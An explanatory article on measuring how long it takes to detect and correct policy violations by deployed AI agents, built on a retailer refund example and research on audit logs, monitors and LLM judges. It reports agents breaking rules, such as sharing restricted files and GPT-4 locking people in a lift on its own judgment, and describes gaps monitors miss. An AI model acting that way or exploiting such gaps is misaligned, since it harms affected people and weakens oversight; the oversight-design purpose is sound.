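# Measuring how long deployed AI policy violations take to detect and correct

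## What counts as a violation, a detection and a correction

Companies and public bodies now let AI systems answer customers, pay refunds, screen applications and change software, often without a person reviewing each decision. The operator is the organisation that runs the system and answers for its decisions. It usually writes rules for the system, such as which requests it may grant, what data it may open and when it must hand over to a member of staff. A dated version of these rules is the stated policy. A violation is any decision or action by the system that departs from the policy in force at the time. This may happen because an update removed a check, or because customers began to ask for things that nobody had tested. An operator can measure how long it took to detect a violation, and then to correct it, provided it has decided beforehand which moments to measure between.

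Deployed AI systems still need monitoring after pre-release tests, because those tests run under controlled conditions and a generative system may produce different outputs from the same input. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers and judged that common terminology for this monitoring is still at an early stage. One workshop participant found it unclear what an organisation should do with a detected anomaly. Engineers who keep online services running and security teams who look for intruders have had terms for most stages of detecting and correcting a problem for years, but they start and stop timing at different points.

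### Violations and bad policies

Suppose a retailer uses a language model as a customer-service agent and lets it issue refunds, but the retailer's policy requires a supervisor's approval for any refund above $200. If the agent refunds $260 without approval, that is a violation, even if any supervisor would have approved it.

Suppose fraudsters learn about the $200 limit and repeatedly claim $190, and the agent pays every time. The retailer loses money, but each payment complies with the policy, so the defect is in the rule. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) likewise distinguishes computer services that fail because they do not comply with their specification from those that fail because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. A measure of policy violations has to exclude the second kind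 of failure, because an agent that follows a bad policy commits no violation from which to start timing. The retailer may also want to know how long it took to notice that $200 was the wrong limit, but that period starts on the day the rule took effect and needs to be reported separately.

Whether an action is a violation also depends on the policy in force at the time. If the retailer raises the limit to $300 on a Wednesday, an unapproved $260 refund from Monday is still a violation, but one from Thursday is not. An operator could therefore end a run of violations by changing the rule to fit the system's behaviour, which may be sensible but does not repair the system.

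Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give a practical example in *Auditable Agents* of how much the count depends on the policy. They scanned the code of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, for security problems. The scan produced 680 findings, and automatic triage set aside 615 of them as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw trusts its plugins by design. Under a policy that treated plugins as untrusted, many of those 615 would presumably have counted as problems. The findings were weaknesses in code, not violations by a running system, but a count of violations depends on the policy in the same way.

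Blocked attempts also need a counting rule. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets human approval for the new version. The first attempt was a violation if the system is defined as the model alone, but not if the system includes the check, because the system then worked as intended. Either definition is acceptable, but changing it halfway through a year would alter both the number of violations and the date of the first one.

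### The chain of events

On a Monday at 09:00 the retailer releases an update that, by mistake, drops the approval step. The table follows the case from there.

| Point in the chain | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fault introduced | The faulty update goes live | Monday 09:00 |
| Onset (first violation) | The agent pays a $260 refund without approval | Monday 09:40 |
| Violation determinable from the record | Monday's approvals reach the central log, and none matches the refund | Tuesday 02:00 |
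| Alert | A monitor flags unapproved refunds | Wednesday 14:00 |
| Human confirmation | An employee checks the cases and agrees | Wednesday 16:30 |
| Containment | The retailer suspends the agent's authority to pay refunds | Thursday 11:00 |
| Notification | The retailer writes to the customers concerned | Friday 10:00 |
| Verified repair | A test shows that the corrected agent asks for approval again | Next Tuesday 16:00 |
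| Redress | The retailer finishes putting customers' accounts right | Three weeks after the repair |
| Public disclosure | The retailer publishes an account of the case | No date; it publishes nothing |

No customer asks for more than $200 in the first 40 minutes, so no violation occurs. Avižienis and colleagues would call the fault dormant during this time. It becomes active when it causes an error, and the error becomes a failure only if it reaches the service that users receive. Someone who compared the new configuration with the old one at 09:20 would have caught the fault before it caused a violation. That counts as prevention and should be recorded separately from fast detection.

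Few real cases have all ten times recorded, and the events need not happen in this order. An angry customer can make a matter public before any monitor flags it. In computer security, attackers sometimes tell the victim about the break-in themselves. They did so in 14% of cases in 2025, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers the investigations of Google's incident-response firm. Intervals can also be negative. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, puts the mean time to exploit a software vulnerability at an estimated minus seven days, meaning that attackers exploited the vulnerability, on average, a week before the vendor released a patch.

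### Where the clock starts

Onset is the time of the first violation in a series with one cause. How easily an operator can find that time depends on the pattern of the violations.

Sometimes a violation happens only once. Suppose an agent misreads a single order, pays $260 and never does it again. Onset is the moment of payment, and by the time anyone notices, there is nothing left to contain. There may be nothing to repair either, since the same input might not produce the same mistake twice. The remaining step is redress, which means reversing the decision or compensating whoever it affected.

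When a fault recurs, as with the faulty update, onset is the first violation, and later violations do not reset it. Finding the onset therefore requires searching backwards from the violation that triggered the alert. The monitor that fires on Wednesday at 14:00 may have reacted to a refund that the agent paid at 13:50. An operator who looks no further will report a detection time of ten minutes for a fault that had been producing violations for more than two days.

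The onset of a violation is harder to date when the agent's behavior drifts gradually. Suppose the policy lets the agent waive the deadline for returns in cases of exceptional hardship, and over several months the agent accepts weaker and weaker reasons. The waivers go from arguable to plainly wrong, with no release or error message to mark the change. Onset is still the first waiver that breaks the rule, but the operator often can't identify it. The operator should then give a range, from the last check that found the agent within the policy to the first that found it outside. If the policy includes a tolerance, for example that no more than 2% of waivers may lack evidence of hardship, the operator can instead date the onset of the drift from the day the share passed 2%, and should state that it has done so. Rao and colleagues list detecting drift among the unsolved problems in monitoring.

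The records that show when a violation began may also have been deleted. Mandiant reports that intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a stealthy piece of malware, lasted 393 days on average, while many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days. Investigators can then establish that an intruder was there, but not how or when the intruder got in. An AI operator who deletes decision logs every quarter will have the same problem with any violation that began more than a quarter ago.

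### Detection, correction and notification latency

Detection latency is the time from onset until the operator first has an alert, a complaint or a finding about the violation. In the refund case it runs from Monday 09:40 to Wednesday 14:00, which is 2 days, 4 hours and 20 minutes.

A complaint counts as a detection because outsiders report many violations. Mandiant found that organisations discovered the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of its 2025 cases, and an external party told them in another 34%. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*, a chapter on site reliability engineering (keeping large online services running), uses a similar rule for operations. Timing starts when customers can first see the impact, even if the company's own monitoring missed it. If a customer had told the retailer's help desk about an odd refund on Tuesday at noon, detection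 latency would be 1 day, 2 hours and 20 minutes, whether or not the help desk passed the message on.

Nian and colleagues define a narrower quantity, audit detection latency. It runs from the earliest violating action to the earliest time at which the violation is determinable from the record, whether or not anybody looks. In the refund case supervisors' approvals reach the central log in a nightly batch, so that until Tuesday at 02:00 nobody could tell from the log whether the $260 refund had approval. That accounts for 16 hours and 20 minutes. During the other 36 hours the evidence was there and no monitor or employee had examined it. The retailer can shorten the first period by sending approvals to the log at once, and the 36 hours by checking the log more often; neither measure does anything for the other delay. (If the log has no field for approvals at all, the case stays undecidable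 however long one waits.)

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what auditing tools can catch from an agent's declared configuration before a run, from the growing log during the run, and from the finished log. A poor score alone doesn't show whether the method was weak or the record contained too little information, and neither does a long detection latency.

An alert does not mean that anyone knows a violation has occurred. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current NIST guide for security teams, treats the alert, the declaration of an incident and the validation of an incident report as separate steps. In the refund case, two and a half hours pass between the alert and an employee's confirmation. Detection latency ends at the alert, so those hours count toward the correction period.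 This seems right, because the retailer had the information and had not yet acted on it. However, a monitor that fires all day will sooner or later fire on a real violation, and its owner can then claim quick detection even though everybody ignored the alert. The time of confirmation is therefore worth recording alongside the time of the alert.

Correction latency is the time from detection to a named end point, and it varies greatly with the end point chosen. The retailer stopped further violations on Thursday at 11:00, 21 hours after the alert. It had a repair that passed a test on the next Tuesday at 16:00, 6 days and 2 hours after the alert. The customers' accounts were in order about 27 days after the alert. A manager who wants a good figure and a regulator who wants a complete one could choose different end points and both accurately call the result the "time to correct".

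Nelson and colleagues also separate these end points. Containment stops an incident from expanding, eradication removes its cause, and recovery ends only after somebody has verified the restored system. Containment also disrupts service in a way that the 21 hours do not measure. In the terms used by Avižienis and colleagues, it replaces an outage (a period of incorrect service) with a shutdown (an intentional halt). The distinction may not matter to customers with a valid $40 claim, because from Thursday to Tuesday the agent pays no refunds, including the small ones it had been handling properly.

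Notification latency is the time from detection until the operator tells an affected party or an authority. The retailer's letter on Friday at 10:00 came 1 day and 20 hours after detection. Nelson and colleagues distinguish notification, a formal message to parties such as affected customers and regulators, from communication with the public. The distinction matters because a press release may not reach any of the people whose accounts are wrong.

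### The older terms

Operations teams usually report averages over many incidents. Mean time to detect (MTTD) is the average time from the start of an incident until the team learns of it, and mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time until the team has fixed the problem. *What is MTTR?*, an explainer from the security vendor Corelight, lists respond, recover and resolve as other meanings of the R, and adds that organisations define even these words differently. Two companies with the same MTTR may therefore have measured different things. Davidovič's *Incident Metrics in SRE* also argues that such averages are poorly suited to making decisions and analysing trends.

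The starting point also varies. TechTarget's *10 important incident response metrics and how to use them* counts the time to detect as part of the time to contain. By that convention, the retailer took 3 days, 1 hour and 20 minutes to contain its violation, compared with 21 hours if the clock starts at detection.

Dwell time, a security term for how long an intruder spends in a network before anyone finds out, is the closest measure to detection latency. Mandiant reports a global median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before, and 122 days for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers. These figures are a poor benchmark for AI systems because they come from cases serious enough for an outside investigation, and the intruders were often trying hard to stay hidden. In contrast, a dropped approval step leaves unapproved refunds visible to anyone who checks.

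### How long and how many

Duration alone does not measure how many decisions went wrong. If volume and error rate are steady, the number of violations is roughly the decision rate times the share of decisions that break the policy times the time from onset to containment. A payment system that makes 5,000 decisions a minute and gets 2% of them wrong after a bad update produces 1,000 violations in ten minutes. A clinic's booking agent that makes 50 decisions a day with the same error rate produces only 30 in a month, but it ranks far worse on latency.

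If the retailer's agent issues 30 unapproved refunds a day, all above $200 and spread evenly around the clock, about 65 go out before the alert and another 26 in the 21 hours between the alert and the suspension. One customer can receive several refunds, so decisions and people need separate counts. The total stops growing once the retailer suspends the agent's authority, but customers with wrong balances still have them until redress, nearly four weeks after the alert.

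The count is often harder to establish than the times. Nelson and colleagues say that estimating an incident's magnitude is one of the most challenging parts of the response, and warn that a superficial search can let the incident continue unnoticed on other targets. If the retailer had sent the same update to a sister shop, the agent there would still be paying unapproved refunds on Thursday afternoon, and Thursday at 11:00 would be the wrong containment time.

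## Writing a policy so that departures from it can be identified

The retailer can date its first violation to Monday at 09:40 because its refund rule specifies an amount and an approval, both of which a log can record. If the rule had only required the agent to be careful with large refunds, two employees reading the same log could disagree about whether a $260 refund broke it, and detection latency would have no agreed starting point. The policy's wording and the facts recorded with each decision therefore limit how much an operator can measure later.

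### Turning the refund rule into a test

The rule requires a supervisor's approval for refunds above $200. A new employee would understand it, but it leaves open several questions that anyone checking thousands of refunds would need answered.

The retailer has to say whether the rule covers only refunds the agent pays itself or also any it prepares for a member of staff to release. The condition also has to be precise. A refund of exactly $200 is not above $200, so it complies. A refund of €190 is worth $209 at 1.10 dollars to the euro but less than $198 at 1.04, so the rule has to specify which exchange rate to use and the date of that rate.

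The rule requires an approval and should say what that approval has to match. If an approval merely has to exist, one for $210 could cover a payment of $2,100. The retailer may also want exceptions, such as full refunds on recalled products without approval. Each exception requires another fact in the record, in this case whether a recall covered the product on that day.

The time window for approval changes the measured latency. If approval must come before payment, the $260 refund breaks the rule when it is paid. If supervisors may approve refunds up to 24 hours afterwards, the same refund becomes a violation only on Tuesday at 09:40. Under that rule, a monitor that flags the refund on Monday evening has found a pending case, which the retailer should not count as a detection.

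The rule also has to specify what counts as evidence. An empty approval field can mean that nobody approved the refund or that the approval was never logged. Nian and colleagues describe the same difficulty for whole phases of an agent's work, and suggest that a log may need explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. The retailer can avoid much of this ambiguity if the rule requires an approval in the central log for any refund above $200. A refund that a supervisor approves by phone but never logs is then a violation, which is harsh on the supervisor but leaves no doubt about how to classify the refund.

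Finally, the retailer should number each version of the policy, name the person who decides doubtful cases, and date that person's rulings. If she rules in June that store credit counts as a refund, the retailer must say whether the ruling also applies to credit the agent granted in May, because the answer can move the onset of the violation by a month.

With these points settled, the test might read as follows. A refund by the agent violates version 3 of the rule if it was worth more than $200 on the day of payment, no recall covers the product, and the central log contains no earlier supervisor approval of that refund for at least that amount. The test needs six fields in addition to the recall data.

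| Log field | Use in the test | Effect if the log lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Comparison with the limit | Nobody can tell which refunds need approval |
| Currency | Conversion into dollars | Foreign refunds near the limit are undecidable |
| Payment time | Order of approval and payment; exchange rate | A late approval looks like a valid one |
| Approval identifier | Link to one approval by one supervisor | Refunds above the limit are undecidable |
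| Approval time | Order of approval and payment | A late approval looks like a valid one |
| Policy version | Choice of limit, $200 or $300 | Refunds between the two limits are undecidable around the date of the change |

### Comply, violate or undecidable

*Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, formalizes the effect of missing fields. It deals with structural policies, which are rules a machine can check against a record, such as a rule that a certain tool needs the user's prior approval. Checking such a rule gives one of three verdicts: comply, violate or undecidable. A case is undecidable if the record lacks information the rule depends on.

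The paper proves that a rule is undecidable if any field it requires is missing from every recorded step that could help to decide it, such as the payment and the approval. Nian and colleagues say that this is not a deep result. It follows directly from their definition, which makes a rule decidable only when all its required fields appear somewhere in the pooled steps. The result still matters in practice. A retailer that logs ten million payments without an approval field cannot check any refund above $200, and logging another ten million payments in the same way does not help. An investigator also cannot restore the field afterwards if it left no trace anywhere.

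The proposition is too strict for some single decisions and too lenient for others. It is too strict for a $40 refund, which is below the approval limit and so complies whether or not the log has an approval field. Only refunds above the limit are undecidable without the field. The proposition is too lenient if the main shop logs approvals and its sister shop does not. It then no longer applies, because the field appears somewhere in the record, but the sister shop's refunds above the limit are still undecidable.

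Nian and colleagues also define a rate, the share of policies that are decidable from the record. A retailer with ten rules, eight of them decidable, scores 80%. The rate gives a rule about greetings the same weight as a rule about payments, and the paper's convention gives an operator with no policies a perfect score. The share of decisions that are undecidable is therefore worth reporting too. If the agent pays 1,000 refunds a month and 100 of them exceed $200, a missing approval field makes only 10% of refunds undecidable, but that 10% includes every refund the rule was written for.

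Audit detection latency is the delay until the record first contains enough evidence to conclude that a violation occurred. It is undefined for violations that can never be established from the record. An operator with a poor log can therefore report a short average because its hardest cases are left out, which creates an incentive to keep poor logs. The average means little unless the operator also publishes the share of cases that cannot be decided from the record.

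Recording the necessary fields need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, their group's program, which checks each tool call before it runs and stores the arguments, the time and the policy decision in a signed record. Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls, blocked all 48 prepared attacks, and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. They have not yet fully audited a deployed system, and their method does not cover rules that depend on meaning, such as a rule against disclosing information that could identify a customer.

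### Facts the agent cannot see

An agent can break a clear rule because it lacks access to the information needed to apply it. Suppose the retailer forbids refunds to accounts under investigation for fraud, but those accounts are listed only in the fraud team's database, which the agent cannot access. If the agent refunds $50 to such an account after a plausible request, it still violates the policy, even though it could not have known about the investigation. Because the agent lacked this information, the fix may be to give it access to the database.

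Wu and Gong (2026), who work at the software company Atlassian, built a test around such cases in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*. In one, a user asks an assistant to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the folder's three files is a staffing document that only HR and management may see, but nothing in the file listing shows this. The researchers wrote 60 cases in which the obvious action breaks a rule and 60 similar cases in which it does not. They ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on all 120 and reviewed the 600 resulting records by hand.

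Each model committed violations in 54 to 59 of its 60 risky cases, for a total of 286 out of 300. When the researchers added the general rules to the models' instructions, still without saying which files or people the rules applied to, the total fell to 122. The effect varied greatly by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed violations in 15 of its 60 risky cases and GPT-5.4 nano in 51. These rates are probably higher than in a cautious deployment, because the instructions also told the models to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions. All the cases involve office email and file sharing. Still, the comparison suggests that telling an agent a rule helps but is not enough when the agent lacks the facts to apply it.

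The same gap limits monitors. A simple filter that searched outgoing text for things like salary terms and sums of money was right 96% of the time when it flagged something, but it found only 40% of the violations. Wu and Gong's checker, Sentinel, had a full model of the organisation's people, documents and projects. It applied each proposed action to a copy of that model and tested whether any of seven conditions would fail. When it could not determine whether a condition held, it sent the user a question. Sentinel blocked 267 of the 304 violations that the reviewers had found and raised five false alarms. The researchers wrote the conditions and test cases themselves, and made sure that the model contained every relevant fact.

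Real organisations rarely have such complete data, so Wu and Gong removed parts of it in a separate experiment. Sentinel found every violation with complete data, 87% on average after they deleted a random tenth of the people and documents, and 52% after they deleted half. Blanking only the label that showed how widely something may circulate reduced the figure to 40%. Sentinel raised no false alarms in the random deletions, so an operator who judged it by its false alarms would not know when it was missing about half the violations.

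A look-back review can also go wrong because facts change after a decision. For example, an agent that is barred from writing to former staff might send a contractor a file on Monday, the day before she leaves. A check on Wednesday against the current staff directory would wrongly report a violation. The operator should store the relevant facts as they stood at the time of the decision, or keep a dated history of them.

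### Compliant steps that add up to a violation

Suppose a customer complains twice about the same $400 purchase. The agent refunds $150 on Monday and another $150 on Thursday, both without approval. Each refund is below $200, but together they total $300.

Whether this is a violation depends on the wording. If the rule covers "a refund above $200", both payments comply and the retailer has a gap in its policy. If it covers refunds that together exceed $200 for one purchase, Thursday's payment is a violation and onset is Thursday. The later payment does not make Monday's a violation. Testing for the second rule requires a purchase identifier in the log and a running total for each purchase, because a reviewer who examines each refund in isolation will not find the violation.

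*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) names and defines this kind of case, in which every step passes the check that applies to it and does its own job correctly, but the whole sequence breaks a policy for the workflow. In its simplest example, a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day makes three purchases of $90, for a total of $270. The paper argues that no improvement in a monitor that looks at single steps can catch this, because no single step contains the evidence. That is correct as long as the monitor sees only the step. A monitor that also receives the day's total would catch the third purchase, but it would then be checking the sequence.

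In another of their examples, a check runs too early. An insurer requires a manager to review any customer with more than $250,000 of losses in five years. The first document shows $210,000 of losses, so the customer passes the check and goes on to an automatic quote. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, bringing the losses to $285,000, but nobody repeats the check before the insurer issues the quote. Kurady and colleagues would fix this by running the existing check again on the final figure, whereas the purchasing agent needs a new check on the daily total.

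Onset is harder to date when several steps each make a small judgement. In a third example, the insurer sends a case to a senior employee if it contains at least three irregularities. The agent first finds four. Later steps explain one as an address error, drop one as a duplicate and classify one as immaterial, which leaves one, and the case goes through without review. Each of these judgements may be defensible. Which one takes the count below three depends only on the order of the steps, so it makes little sense to call that step the violation. It seems better to date the onset from when the system committed to a decision without the required review.

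Summaries can have a similar effect. Kurady and colleagues describe an application that contains five facts relevant to the decision. Each stage summarizes the previous stage's output, and the human reviewer sees only one of the five facts and approves. Because every summary is accurate, someone can find the error only by checking the original application.

The paper reports no experiment and no estimate of how often such violations occur. Three of its four authors use runctrl.ai addresses, and the paper proposes a system for detecting the problem it describes. The arithmetic still holds, and the paper states some limits of its proposed detector. If a step deletes an irregularity instead of marking it as resolved, nobody can later recount the original four, so the case can never be decided. If the customer with the two $150 refunds uses two accounts, a running total per account will miss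 what a total per person would show.

### Policies in ordinary language

The rules discussed so far concern sums, approvals and recipients. Developers of general-purpose models also publish long documents on how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Some statements in these documents are specific, but many call for judgement, such as that the model should be objective or assume that users have good intentions. Identifying when a model first departed from such a statement requires judging whether individual responses comply, and researchers increasingly use other language models for this.

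In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for situations in which such documents give no clear answer. They sampled 150,000 pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had models write user requests in which the two values conflict. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios. They then measured how far the responses of twelve models from four companies diverged.

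Zhang and colleagues next tested whether five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's own Model Spec. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted as judges. Each read the whole document, the request and the response, and rated the response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. The majority of judges faulted the answers of all five models in 1.1% of 1,000 randomly drawn scenarios, and in 5.1% of 1,000 scenarios on which the OpenAI models had disagreed strongly. When all five answers to a request fail, it may be that no answer could have passed. They found requests where this seemed to be so, because giving the information broke a safety rule and refusing broke the principle of assuming good intentions. An operator who counted such a case as a violation would be measuring how long it took to detect and correct a fault in the policy rather than in the model's behavior.

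The judges also disagreed with one another. Across 5,000 responses, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 agreed on 67.5% of responses, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini on 72.4%, and o3 and Gemini on 76.8%. These percentages look better than they are, since judges who flagged responses at random at these rates would still agree about half the time. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

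kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance-corrected agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues report a score of 0.42, based on average observed agreement of 72.3% and chance agreement of about 52%. The researchers checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the document rather than carelessness. In one case, a response used an invented example to explain how a bank might assess a loan. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted it as educational, while o3 faulted it for giving financial advice without a disclaimer. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so judges would presumably agree more often on ordinary requests.

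Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, compared statements within such documents, taking 46 from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from the 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution and 23 from a set of rules by Google. They generated 20 test prompts for each statement. A model from each company then judged that company's models against that company's document, and average compliance was 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. The ranking means little because the documents differ in difficulty and the judges differ in strictness. The differences between statements are more useful here. For example, the researchers found it easy to evaluate OpenAI's rule that refusals should typically take one sentence, with a brief apology and no preaching.

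A statement on preventing imminent harm caused more trouble. It tells the model to acknowledge its lack of training and offer only generic advice. Several models responded to an emergency by explaining how to perform CPR, and the judges marked them as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues consider these scores artificially low because the judges followed the letter of the statement against its spirit. But the judges were arguably right. If the policy permits only generic advice, detailed instructions depart from it, and the remedy is to change the statement. An operator needs to choose between these readings in advance, because the first CPR answer starts a violation under the judges' reading, while under the other there is no violation to time.

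### Precise rules and broad principles

The main reason to write precise rules is so that different people, or the same person a month later, reach the same verdict. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) offers some support for this. Three human annotators and the model GPT-4.1 checked 1,200 responses against about 20 specifications each, making 24,720 judgements, and the kappa between humans and model was 0.86. That is far above the 0.42 in the stress test, but the two figures are not strictly comparable, because the stress test used requests chosen to be hard. The paper's own authors also helped with the annotation behind the higher figure, so they probably understood the specifications unusually well.

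Precise rules also fail in ways that principles do not, because the people who write them cannot foresee every situation. A broad standard can cover cases that nobody had thought of. For example, paying the fraudsters who claim $190 at a time complies with the refund rule but would violate a principle against paying suspicious claims. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) accept this argument for human law but doubt that it applies to AI. Courts can work with vague statutes because they follow precedents, hear appeals and apply shared principles of interpretation. The training methods that use written principles for AI have no comparable safeguards. He and colleagues illustrate the risk with an experiment in which GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. After being told of a deadly epidemic and a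 curfew, it locked a couple inside for their own protection. It later released them on the grounds that further confinement would do more harm than good.

Two proposed methods borrow from the law to reduce disagreement about what a rule means. One revises the rule repeatedly until a panel of model judges disagrees less about it, and the other gives the judges instructions on how to interpret it. On 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, both methods made the judges' verdicts significantly more consistent. Judges can still agree on a reading that the operator never intended, so a person who knows the rule's purpose has to check the result.

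An operator can also compare drafts of a policy before deploying anything. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) propose asking a group of people whether a draft permits each of a set of realistic cases. If x is the average answer on a case, with 1 for "permitted" and 0 for "prohibited", the disagreement score for that case is 4x(1 − x), which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the group splits evenly. For example, if 24 of 30 employees think a draft permits a certain refund, x is 0.8 and the score is 0.64. The operator can then compare drafts by their average score over all cases, provided the same people judge the same cases. The researchers also used language models in place of people, and the two sets of scores correlated substantially in the one domain where they compared them.

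Dong and colleagues cite evidence that ambiguity of this kind has later consequences. In Hall and Paschal's work on prediction markets, a score for a contract's clarity helped predict whether it would end in a dispute. In a study by Clifford and colleagues, different systems that applied the same written constitution agreed only 73% of the time. Dong and colleagues also tested two large public discussions and found no sign that more ambiguous statements attracted broader support. This counts against a common defence of vague wording, that it helps people with different views accept a common text.

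Most operators will use precise tests for some rules and principles for others. Precise tests suit rules about payments, permissions and approvals. Tone and hardship are harder to test precisely, so the best option for them is probably a principle with worked examples and a named decision-maker, though operators should expect less certainty about when violations occurred.

### Disagreement and the dates of onset and confirmation

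The agent discussed earlier waives return deadlines in cases of exceptional hardship and gradually accepts weaker reasons. Suppose the retailer notices on 1 June and asks two reviewers to find the first improper waiver. One chooses a case from 3 March and the other a case from 20 April, so detection latency is either 90 or 42 days. A better log would not resolve the disagreement, because both reviewers have read the same file and disagree about what hardship means. The retailer can report both figures, or it can ask the person it has named to decide doubtful cases and report her answer with the range.

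False flags from a model judge make the estimated onset date earlier. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of proper waivers and the agent grants 50 a week. Even if the agent makes no mistakes, the judge will flag one waiver a week on average, and the chance of at least one false flag among the first 200 is about 98%. Someone who takes the earliest flagged waiver as the onset will therefore usually choose a date near the start of the search period, whenever that is. A human reviewer should confirm the early flags before the retailer uses any of them as the onset.

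Using several judges reduces this problem, but the result then depends on how the operator combines their votes. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed most, Zhang and colleagues found that a majority of judges faulted all five models in 9.7% of cases. When a flag from any one judge was enough, the figure was 49.4%. For a series of decisions over time, a rule that accepts any single flag gives the same onset as a majority rule or an earlier one.

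How a policy is written also affects confirmation. In the refund case, an employee confirmed the alert in two and a half hours because she only had to look for an approval. Under the hardship rule, one reviewer may reject the alert on Wednesday and a more senior colleague may accept it on Friday. If the log keeps only the final verdict, it will look as though nobody examined the case for two days. The retailer should store each verdict with its time, the reviewer and the policy version applied.

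The judge needs a version number as well. In *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering language models towards an organisation's values, a second model scored responses that a first model had already judged, and the kappa between the two ranged from 0.48 to 0.62. For one set of responses, the first judge put compliance at 60.8% and the second at 44.8%. An operator who replaced the first judge with the second would see measured compliance fall by 16 points and might record the onset of a violation that never took place. The operator can avoid this by having both judges score the same set of old cases before switching.

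## How sampling and alarm thresholds set the expected delay

Before any violation has happened, an operator can estimate how long one would go unnoticed. The estimate depends on how many decisions someone checks, how often they check, and how much evidence it takes to raise an alarm.

### Audits and random reviews

The simplest design is a periodic audit that finds every violation present. If a fault is equally likely to begin at any time between two audits, the mean detection latency is half the interval. For a weekly audit, the mean is 3.5 days and the maximum is seven, plus the time the audit takes. The retailer can check its refund rule this way because a program can test the whole log. Running the program every hour would cut the mean to half an hour.

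An audit may also miss a fault. If audits are spaced T apart and each has an independent chance p of finding the fault, the mean detection latency is T(1/p − 1/2). Weekly audits that each have a 50% chance of finding the fault therefore take 10.5 days on average to detect it.

The rule about waiving return deadlines for exceptional hardship is harder to automate, so somebody has to read cases, and a large retailer can only afford to read a sample. Suppose its refund agent makes 20,000 decisions a day and, after a faulty update, 0.1% of them violate the policy. Reviewers read 200 decisions a day, chosen at random, and recognise 80% of the violations they read. That percentage is their sensitivity. On average they find 200 × 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.16 violations a day, and the mean wait for the first one is the reciprocal:

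mean latency = 1 / (reviews per day × violation rate × sensitivity) = 1 / 0.16 = 6.25 days

The wait varies a lot around this mean. The chance that the fault is still undetected after t days is about e^(−0.16t), which gives a median of 4.3 days and a 95th percentile of about 19. The agent commits 20 violations a day, so about 125 occur before the mean detection time. The retailer would need 1,250 reviews a day to cut the mean to one day.

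The figure of 125 does not depend on how common the violations are. Reviewers see 1% of decisions and recognise 80% of the violations among them, so each violation has a 0.8% chance of being detected, and the mean number of violations up to the first detection is 1/0.008, or 125. If the fault affected only 0.01% of decisions, the mean wait would rise to 62.5 days, but the mean number of violations would still be 125. An operator that mainly wants to limit how many customers a fault affects can therefore plan from coverage and sensitivity without guessing the violation rate.

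Choosing better cases to review can shorten the wait more than hiring more reviewers. If waivers make up 1,000 of the 20,000 decisions and all the violations are among them, reviewers who check 200 waivers a day find 3.2 violations a day, and the mean wait falls to 7.5 hours. The retailer should still review some other decisions, because if it reviewed only waivers it would never find a fault that affected only other decisions.

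### When violations cluster or vary

The formula assumes that reviewers pick each decision independently, that the violation rate stays constant, and that reviewers are as likely to recognise one violation as another.

Suppose the reviewers still read 200 decisions a day but save time by taking them as four whole batches of 50 from the day's 400 batches. If all 20 violations come from one shop and fall into one batch, the reviewers have a 1% chance of opening that batch each day, so the mean wait is 100 days. The mean would have stayed at 6.25 days, wherever the violations were, if they had drawn the 200 decisions individually.

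Violations can also cluster in time. A fault in a monthly process might produce 600 violations in one day instead of 20 every day. On that day 3% of decisions break the rule, so 200 random reviews have a 99% chance of catching at least one violation. But if the reviewers read that day's sample the next morning, all 600 violations will already have happened.

Different faults have different violation rates, and using the average rate underestimates the mean wait. Suppose half of all faults affect 0.19% of decisions and the other half affect 0.01%. The average rate is still 0.1%, which gives a wait of 6.25 days. But the mean waits for the two groups are 3.3 and 62.5 days, which average about 33 days.

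A sensitivity of 80% could mean that reviewers miss one violation in five at random, or that they all overlook one particular kind. More reviews help only in the first case. Planting known violations of several kinds can show which it is.

### Alarms on a stream of scores

A language model acting as a judge can score all 20,000 decisions, but it will flag some proper ones by mistake. A single flag is therefore weak evidence of a violation, and the operator has to notice when flags become more frequent. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) takes this approach to monitoring, reducing each interaction to a score and looking for a change in the distribution of scores, whether the cause lies in the model, its tools or the users' requests. Statisticians first developed this method, called change detection, for quality control in factories.

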